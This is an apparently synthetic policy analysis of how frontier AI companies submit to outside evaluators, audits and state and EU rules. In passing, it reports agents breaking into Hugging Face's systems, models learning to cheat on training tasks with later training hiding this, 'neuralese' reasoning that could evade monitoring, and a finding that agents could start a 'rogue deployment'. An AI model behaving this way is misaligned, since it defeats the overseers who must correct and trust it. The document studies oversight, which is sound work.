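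In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. Anthropic then changed the report, and METR reviewed the new version. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in some places.

The May review was much more critical. METR again had confidential material, but it didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR reached the same verdict in an updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). This verdict doesn't imply that METR thought the risk was high, since a conclusion can be right even if the argument for it is weak.

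This is the best evidence so far that Anthropic's arrangement can produce real scrutiny. Anthropic gave METR confidential material, and METR publicly rejected one of the company's main arguments. The episode also shows a problem with the trigger for mandatory reviews, which depends on Anthropic's own judgment of whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. METR found the company's reasoning about that area inadequate.

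### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta check themselves

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises an internal review rather than an outside one. At least every 12 months, OpenAI will assess whether the framework is adequate and, for its obligations under the European code of practice, whether the company has failed to follow it. If OpenAI finds a failure, it will draw up a plan to fix it.

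OpenAI carries out this assessment itself, and its legal department helps decide what triggers one. It also promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", which it lists among its internal governance practices. Important changes to the framework go to board committees or directors for oversight, and OpenAI publishes a record of them within 30 days. It doesn't promise to publish the assessment, so the public may see that the framework has changed without learning what went wrong.

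The yearly assessment also covers only the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI could complete the assessment without checking whether it had followed the Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's firmer promise on third-party testing.

Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this section "thin". Google says it has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns. But according to the analysis, the section doesn't specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Without those details, a compliance reviewer would struggle to test whether Google had followed its process.

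An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, version 2.0, was more specific on this point. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, it had the company's AGI Safety Council periodically review how the framework was being implemented. The council is internal, but outsiders could at least see which body was responsible for the review.

Meta's current framework assigns oversight of compliance to an internal function. This is an improvement on the July 2025 edition, in which the institute found no mention of internal or external audits and couldn't tell which leaders were responsible for overseeing risk. Internal reviewers know the company and can see sensitive files without creating new security risks, and Homewood and colleagues recommend them as a complement to outside reviewers. But they work for the people whose decisions they review, and readers have no independent way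 to check their conclusions.

### Where "audit" means security

The institute also compared what the 2025 frameworks said about audits, using the European code of practice as its standard. Under the code, companies should have someone assure the board that their processes for managing severe risks are adequate, with help from external auditors where appropriate.

Its findings mostly concerned security. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework called for audits of the company's security programme and recommended sampling the controls to see whether they worked. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required regular third-party audits of the security around models at the High threshold. Google mentioned auditing only as an example of a possible safeguard. Neither Meta nor xAI mentioned audits.

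So a company can truthfully say that independent auditors check its safety controls even if no outsider has ever checked whether it follows its framework. Google now writes that its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which people try to break in. This also tests security rather than whether Google follows its framework, and Google doesn't say in the framework whether the testers are outsiders.

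Anthropic's certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is a less clear-cut case, because this international standard covers how an organisation manages AI, which is closer to the subject of a safety framework than ISO 27001 is. But the certifier checks Anthropic against the standard's requirements. Anthropic could meet them all and still break a promise that appears only in its own policy, such as the one to publish a Risk Report at least every six months.

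### G42 and the second-tier developers

In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues named G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, alongside Anthropic as having committed to outside compliance reviews. They named neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind, both of which have much stronger models than G42. Having the most dangerous models and the most money therefore doesn't fully explain which companies promise these reviews.

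Being at the frontier is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for making the promise. G42 may have wanted to reassure foreign customers and governments, or it may have expected the review to be easy because its models posed less risk. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. G42 may also have changed its framework since, and a promise to commission a review isn't evidence that one has taken place.

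xAI took a different approach in its framework of August 2025. It intended to publish information about its own adherence to the framework, or make it available for third-party review, with redactions where necessary. A self-report like this would give outsiders something to challenge, but xAI would decide what went into it. xAI has replaced that edition more than once, so the intention holds only if the current text repeats it.

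There is no clear sign that Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere or Magic has promised an outside compliance review. All five are on METR's list of companies with frameworks, but Homewood and colleagues didn't name any of them as having made this commitment. Homewood and colleagues may not have listed every company that had, and the five may have revised their frameworks since. Under the Seoul commitments, a company without such reviews should at least say so.

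## Evaluators who work inside the company

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments relied largely on documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. After the first review, in October 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not have held up against a developer that tried to game them. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and who can look for evidence that the company didn't think to share or preferred not to share. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working there on roughly these terms.

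### What someone inside can see

Outside evaluators typically get a few weeks to test a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that these evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. Improving these conditions would help, but some of the evidence about a company's risks is outside the model.

Training records are an example. A model may learn to cheat on its tasks during training, and later training may hide this behavior without removing it. A tester with access only to the finished model might never trigger the cheating, but someone who can read the records could see when it began and how the company responded.

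Internal logs can also expose failures that testing the public version could miss. An evaluator who could read them might have noticed that bioweapon filters were missing for contractors, even if attacks on the public version showed that its filters worked.

Embedded evaluators may also hear staff argue over whether to release a model. A company can explain in a system card why it released the model and leave out the objections of engineers who wanted to wait.

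Customers can't access the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents, so testing those systems also requires someone inside the company. METR's publication list, *Updates*, includes a March 2026 exercise in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR had a broader look inside four companies that spring. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information such as how they used these models internally. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously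 without human knowledge. METR could hardly have reached this conclusion from the public products, because it depended on what the agents could do inside the companies. But the assessment covered only four weeks, and a company can change its models and safeguards considerably in the months afterward.

### Six people at Anthropic

The METR team has office space at Anthropic, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, which is based on the company's announcement. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. This could be as useful as the computer access, since employees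 often know about problems that nobody has written down.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Each exclusion has a reasonable purpose and a drawback. Customers expect privacy, but an evaluator who can't see their data can't fully check what Anthropic reports about misuse. Privilege protects a company's conversations with its lawyers, but a company that wanted to hide an awkward discussion could bring a lawyer into it. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this.

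Architecture, the design of the model itself, is the hardest of the three. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The stakes could be high because developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out. A new design might let the model do more of this reasoning in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read, and the monitoring would then catch less. An evaluator who didn't know about the change could overestimate how well the monitoring worked.

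METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, which according to CNA include customer data, privileged information and certain architectural details. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained.

Suppose METR concludes that a safeguard is unreliable, partly because of how Anthropic designed the model, and Anthropic removes the paragraph on the design. Readers would still see the conclusion, and METR could tell them that Anthropic had removed important support for it. They couldn't judge who was right, but they would know there was a dispute, and a regulator or board member could ask about it. METR did something similar in its spring report on the four companies, where it said the redacted material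 had not been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

Anthropic seems to have softened its position somewhat to reach these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets. In a later Reuters story, republished by NDTV, a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had become more open in the talks.

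The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms let METR be open about redactions, and METR says its report will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. It is less clear whether METR got private interviews or timely publication. Talking to staff in a shared office is not the same as interviewing them confidentially, and the press accounts of the deal mention no deadline for publication.

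### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic defends the arrangement by comparing it with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that METR is at Anthropic by agreement, while a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave.

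Another difference is size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people with an employee's access also have an employee's volume of documents to read. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up.

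A small team can still find serious problems, as the lone METR employee did in three weeks in March. But that employee had a defined target. A team assigned to review risks across a whole company has to choose what to leave unread, and it may skip something important.

The secrecy rules make the shortage worse. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, so the six can't simply pass a difficult question to a colleague who knows the subject better. METR could reduce this problem by stating in each report which parts of the company it didn't examine.

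Anthropic has good reason to want this separation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes similar barriers within METR, where researchers can see only the transcripts of models they have permission to work on. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Having the embedded team work on Anthropic's hardware should reduce this danger, because fewer secrets need to leave the company.

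### SecureBio, Faculty and the lower tiers

METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. The company is developing three tiers of access, which NDTV describes as follows:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
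| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that also tested GPT-5, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Because SecureBio is in the first tier, it needs Anthropic's permission to publish, so readers of a favourable review won't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights after this review.

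There is a case for starting cautiously in biology, where a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon. But fixed redaction categories could address that risk, as they do in the upper tiers. A general power of approval also lets a company block findings that are merely embarrassing.

Anthropic announced in September that it was working on a partnership with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, that would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. The reports don't place Faculty in a tier. Anthropic describes all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It is also in talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into.

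Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, which it takes to mean that they own no part of the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. This excludes a small firm that depends on Anthropic's fees, but it is a weak test for a company as large as Accenture. A contract worth many millions might be a tiny share of Accenture's income and still matter a great deal to the managers responsible for it. If Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt AI models, it has a further reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make them. Disclosing the value of all business between Anthropic and Accenture would let readers judge how serious the conflict of interest is.

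### Who pays METR

METR says on its website that it has taken no funding from AI companies, relies mainly on donations, and can't accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its funders include Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

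METR also takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, which counts the investigation of the Hugging Face incident as one of them. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the attack. The findings appeared in August 2026.

Although the work was unpaid, a reader commenting on LessWrong, a discussion forum, argued that *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* couldn't count as independent, because OpenAI could redact content it disliked. The reader added that OpenAI could also end the arrangement, refuse access in future or stop providing free tokens, the credit METR uses to run the company's models.

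METR acknowledges that it uses "significant free tokens" from developers. Its new funding makes this dependence less serious, since it could pay for tokens on any model on sale. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model or a company's incident records, so it needs developers to keep granting access for work that requires either. In principle, this could make METR as cautious with developers as a firm is with a client whose next fee it needs.

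METR's record suggests the pressure hasn't silenced it. METR rejected one of Anthropic's main arguments in May, and Anthropic gave it wider access in October. Still, readers can't see what METR might have softened during negotiations, and other companies may react to criticism differently.

Unlike METR, Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark for Meta, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* argues that a functioning evaluation industry needs to pay evaluators fairly, but says Apollo doesn't accept work where payment depends on the outcome. METR's approach gives the evaluator less reason to please the developer, but it relies on donors, who may not want to pay indefinitely for inspections of some of the world's richest companies. A fund that all developers had to pay into, with someone else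 choosing the evaluators, would avoid both problems.

METR was once reluctant to call itself an auditor. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Whether METR would expand this work depended partly on whether governments required access and how keen companies were to give it. Anthropic has now agreed to give access, but it decides which organisations get it.

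### OpenAI's pledge and three dismissals

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators as the first step of a plan to slow AI development. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would follow Anthropic in expanding access for third-party evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

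Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The former employees and OpenAI disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

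Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He called the dismissals "pretextual". Wang warned that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

OpenAI says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a spokesperson's statement, taken from the Wall Street Journal, that an internal investigation had confirmed they mishandled such information outside established procedures. OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It later referred to a "significant breach of trust".

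The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The three have given specific accounts of what OpenAI told them, but they have an interest in how people see their departure. OpenAI may know of a serious leak that it can't describe without making things worse, but its published statements are too general to check. thezvi writes that most people outside OpenAI who have discussed the case believe the researchers, but allows that the company could have been justified.

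On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and those elsewhere. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to bringing in third-party evaluators.

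Embedded evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk, and this case shows why employees might not be, whichever account is right. If Korbak's account is accurate, an employee responsible for dealing with METR lost their job for doing that work. If OpenAI's is accurate, three experienced researchers misjudged or ignored the limits on what they could share. Other employees who aren't sure of the limits will find it safest to say little. Written rules on what staff can tell evaluators, together with the private interviews that METR proposed, would protect the company's secrets better than leaving employees to guess.

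OpenAI hasn't cut METR off completely. On October 22, METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities. The access was valuable, though they may have done much of the work before the dismissals. The exercise covered one system for a limited time, so it resembles Anthropic's March exercise more than its October arrangement. METR's list of publications up to November 5 mentions no standing team at OpenAI, so there is little public sign yet that OpenAI has matched what Anthropic now provides.

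### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The voluntary accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outsider to check as well, and has an independent board committee oversee all this.

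For the third layer, each company promises to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This outsider is to make "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it.

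This is a firmer promise of outside review than most signatories make in their frameworks. But the auditor checks whether controls work as the company intended, so a company that sets modest aims for its controls could pass easily. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires them to be published. A company could hire a consultancy for a short annual check, file the report with its board and plausibly claim to have complied.

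IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the companies expect to meet regularly to agree on standards, and that the accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Those meetings could settle how much access an auditor needs and what the public should learn. Until they do, the clause is loose enough that a brief visit by an accountant could satisfy it as well as Anthropic's arrangement with METR could.

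*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists six companies as signatories, and Microsoft and Amazon aren't among them. Either may have made a similar promise separately, but no such promise is well documented. Microsoft's agreements with CAISI and UK AISI provide for government tests of its models, which differ from audits of its internal controls. Amazon has worked with METR on a pilot risk assessment, so it has some experience of letting an evaluator in, but the pilot doesn't commit it to doing so again.

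Among the signatories, only Anthropic has clearly gone further since September. Since the accord, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report and work on the exercise at OpenAI, but nothing on Google, Meta, NVIDIA or xAI. These four may have chosen other auditors without announcing it. Google and Meta had already given METR access to their internal models in the spring, before they were asked to sign the accord. METR lists xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens. It doesn't list NVIDIA as a partner, and the accord may be NVIDIA's first promise of this kind.

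The latest known editions of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all predate the September pledges and don't include them. Anthropic could therefore reduce METR's team from six people to two, or end the arrangement, without amending its policy, just as it could drop its agreement with CAISI.

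## What the law requires regardless of the framework

Anthropic must comply with California law, whereas its arrangement with METR is voluntary. Since January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union regulates many of the same companies through its AI Act, and New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's.

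### What California requires

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether safeguards work (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model would help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

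The Act doesn't specify how many third parties a company should use, when they should test or what access they should get. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, and developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company that used no outsiders could probably comply by saying so, much as it could under the "if at all" wording in the Seoul commitments.

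SB 53 is stricter about promises a company has already made. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and if it doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Anything a company says it "will" do in the framework it publishes under the Act is therefore a legal duty, though anything it says it "may" do remains optional. The maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company these rules cover, and a far smaller share for Google or Amazon. Companies would probably worry more about a public lawsuit than about the fine.

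A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and how far third-party evaluators were involved. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the last item as covering evaluators "if any", so a report could comply by stating that there were none. The company doesn't have to name its testers or describe their access.

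The deadline is the more useful part. Google would now break the law if it released a model covered by the Act and published its report three weeks later, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Giving an outside evaluator access to a model doesn't count as releasing it, so a company can give METR early access without publishing a transparency report. A model that only the company's staff use doesn't require a report either, but the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months, unless it tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

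Meta promised authorities such summaries "as appropriate", and neither Google nor Anthropic promised them in their frameworks. If the Act covers these three companies, they must now give the summaries to California. But the public can't read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Act gives the office no power to test models itself.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing severe risks when they report a serious danger, or a breach of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators aren't on this list, so an employee who took the same concern to METR couldn't clearly rely on the protection. The uncertainty that followed OpenAI's three dismissals therefore largely remains.

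### Outside tests under the European code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Companies can meet these duties by signing and following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter (in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) contains a much firmer commitment to outside testing than any of the companies' frameworks.

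A signatory "will ensure" that qualified independent evaluators, as well as the company itself, test its model for systemic risks before the model goes on the EU market. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the independent testing requirement stayed in the final text despite earlier discussions about removing it.

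The evaluators must be independent of the company financially, operationally and in their management. They should get adequate time and adequate access, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Under the code, 20 business days (four weeks) is enough for most risks and methods. No outside tester of GPT-5 had more than about three weeks of continuous access.

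A company can skip the outside test if it looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to find one. This is one of two exceptions, and it requires the company to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company could make its search fail by offering poor terms, though it would have to justify the missing test to the European AI Office, which oversees these models.

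The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, which the code calls the safe reference model. Three conditions apply:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk.
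- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Suppose a company released a large model in May 2025 and now wants to sell a cheaper one that scores slightly worse. The older model can serve as the reference because it was on the market before the code came out in July 2025. It qualifies even if no outsider ever tested it, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Outsiders might then never test either model.

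A company that trails OpenAI can't normally use OpenAI's model as its reference, because it would need all the information needed for a full risk assessment of that model, including its weights. It would have to compare its new model with another of its own, or perhaps with a well-documented open model. So if the new model is the company's most capable yet, it would usually need an outside test, even if a competitor had released a stronger one a year earlier.

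After a model's release, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and those rules can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. The contract excerpts OpenAI published contain no such deadline. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt here as well.

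### What the AI Office sees and the public doesn't

Signatories give the AI Office their full framework and, by the time a model goes on the market, a Model Report on its risks. They can't redact the report unless national security law requires it. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

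The Model Report explains why the company accepts the remaining risk. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, describes what access outside evaluators had, and attaches their reports where confidentiality allows. If no outsider took part, the company has to explain which exemption applied.

The company has to publish a summary of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that qualifies as similarly safe.

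So officials in Brussels can know far more than readers of the public frameworks do. For example, the code requires measurable tiers for the four main risks, so xAI may have described tiers to the AI Office that its public framework leaves undefined.

### Who signed

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to extracts on the website AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic and Amazon signed as well. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers outside testing. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

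Meta and xAI are the two second-tier developers closest to the frontier. Meta's framework is much more specific about what the company will publish, but only xAI has accepted the code's duty to bring in outside evaluators. Meta must still show by some other means that it meets its obligations under the AI Act. The Act requires companies to evaluate these models and deliberately try to make them misbehave, but it doesn't specify whether outsiders or the company's own staff do this.

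### Audits in Illinois and a new regulator in New York

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the only one of the three state laws that requires independent audits. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will need an audit every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The law sets detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

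According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act's requirements for safety frameworks. Illinois will therefore require every large frontier developer to undergo a compliance review, which only Anthropic has clearly promised in its current framework. Unlike the White House accord, the Illinois law is binding. But an auditor has no evident basis for failing a company that has followed a weak framework.

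Large developers will also report to a second state, Illinois, sending its emergency management agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). As in California, transparency reports must state the extent of any third-party evaluators' involvement, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

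New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish frameworks from January 1, 2027, but not to have them audited. It adds to outside scrutiny mainly by creating an office inside the state's financial regulator, which will administer the Act and enforce parts of it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that, before the law took effect, legislators cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million.

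California's 2026 law on a register of AI auditors can help a company find an auditor, but SB 53 doesn't require any developer to hire one. The first frontier developers with a legal reason to use the register may be those preparing to comply with Illinois's audit requirement.

These state laws could also be temporary. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Congress could override the Illinois law before the first audit.

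### Four companies and two tests

California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting the companies it controls or that control it. Illinois and New York use the same revenue figure.

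Later training counts towards the total. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model meets the threshold.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It has no revenue test, though it simplifies some duties for small firms. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the EU threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to narrow it to the most advanced ones.

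| Company | Revenue above $500 million | Model above 10²⁶ operations | Duties in California | Position in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Evidently, since it writes documents for SB 53 | Full | Signed the code |
| Meta | Yes | Probably, but hard to confirm | Full, if it passes the compute test | Did not sign; the AI Act still applies |
| Amazon | Yes | Unclear | Full, if it passes the compute test; otherwise none | Signed; the safety chapter applies if it has a model with systemic risk |
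| Cohere | Apparently not | Unlikely | None, or a basic report if it passes the compute test | Signed; the safety chapter applies if it has a model with systemic risk |

Three of the four companies are far above the revenue limit, so revenue does little to determine which of them the law covers. Compute is harder to check because developers often keep the figure secret. Meta did publish one for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. That model used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European limit and below the Californian one. Meta's newer models may well have used more. An unfinished training run also counts if the company intends to use enough compute, but outsiders can rarely see such runs.

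The test concerns who trained the model, so selling Anthropic's models through its cloud business doesn't make Amazon their developer. Amazon's status depends on the compute used for its own models, and the public evidence doesn't clearly show whether any of them used enough to qualify.

Cohere is private and publishes no accounts, but nothing suggests its revenue reached $500 million in 2025. If it trained a model above California's limit, it would have to publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. It wouldn't have to publish a risk assessment or disclose whether outsiders had tested the model. Cohere's signature on the EU code may not add much either, because the code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

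California's legislators seem to have anticipated this problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether people outside the company can verify who meets them.

### Why OpenAI's legal text promises less

OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. This is the only document that SB 53 clearly requires OpenAI to follow, and it uses the weaker "may" for outside testing. If OpenAI stopped using outside testers, California's attorney general would have little in that document to enforce.

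SB 53 applies only indirectly to the Preparedness Framework's firmer promise. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI could breach this rule by claiming outside tests that never happened, but it would be harder to challenge the company for quietly ending outside testing.

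OpenAI's legal text is also looser than the European code it is meant to follow. The code, which OpenAI signed, requires outside evaluation unless an exemption applies, but OpenAI's own summary presents this as optional. The code also requires a new Model Report every six months unless the model's abilities, tendencies and tools "have not changed", while OpenAI lets itself skip the update if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The odd exemption for a company about to release a stronger model, however, comes from the code itself.

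The legal document does promise details of risk assessments at launch, so it isn't weaker on every point. But SB 53 requires a report by then anyway, so OpenAI gave up nothing by promising one. Promising outside tests would have added an obligation, because SB 53 doesn't require them but the state could have enforced the promise once it was in the framework.

Unless Anthropic's separate legal documents repeat its policy's promise of an annual compliance review, the company could probably break that promise without violating SB 53. Like Anthropic, other companies have an incentive to avoid firm commitments in their legal frameworks. The Illinois audits will strengthen that incentive, because a company can easily pass an audit if its framework mostly says what it "may" do.

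### The differences that remain

California's law removes several differences between the companies that meet both of its tests. Google and xAI have to report on a new model by release day, although their frameworks set no date. Microsoft and Amazon have to disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments. Any company that studies the risks of its internal models has to tell the state what it found. From 2028, Illinois will also require compliance audits of companies that have only ever checked themselves.

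The state laws leave the quality of scrutiny mostly to the companies. Two developers could both report that third-party evaluators were involved, even if one had its public product tested for two days and the other gave METR a desk and access to internal tools. Neither California nor the EU requires embedded evaluators or an outside adequacy review, and access for CAISI and UK AISI still depends on voluntary agreements. Meta's detailed list of what it will publish goes well beyond the summary California requires, so readers may learn much more from one company's report than from another's.

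Outside testing before release still differs between Meta and the companies that signed the European code. The law also does little to narrow the gap between large and small developers. If Magic falls below both the revenue and model-size thresholds, none of these laws lets outsiders see its safety tests, and they have to rely on the promises in its own policy.

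## Ratings across companies and the case for asking less of followers

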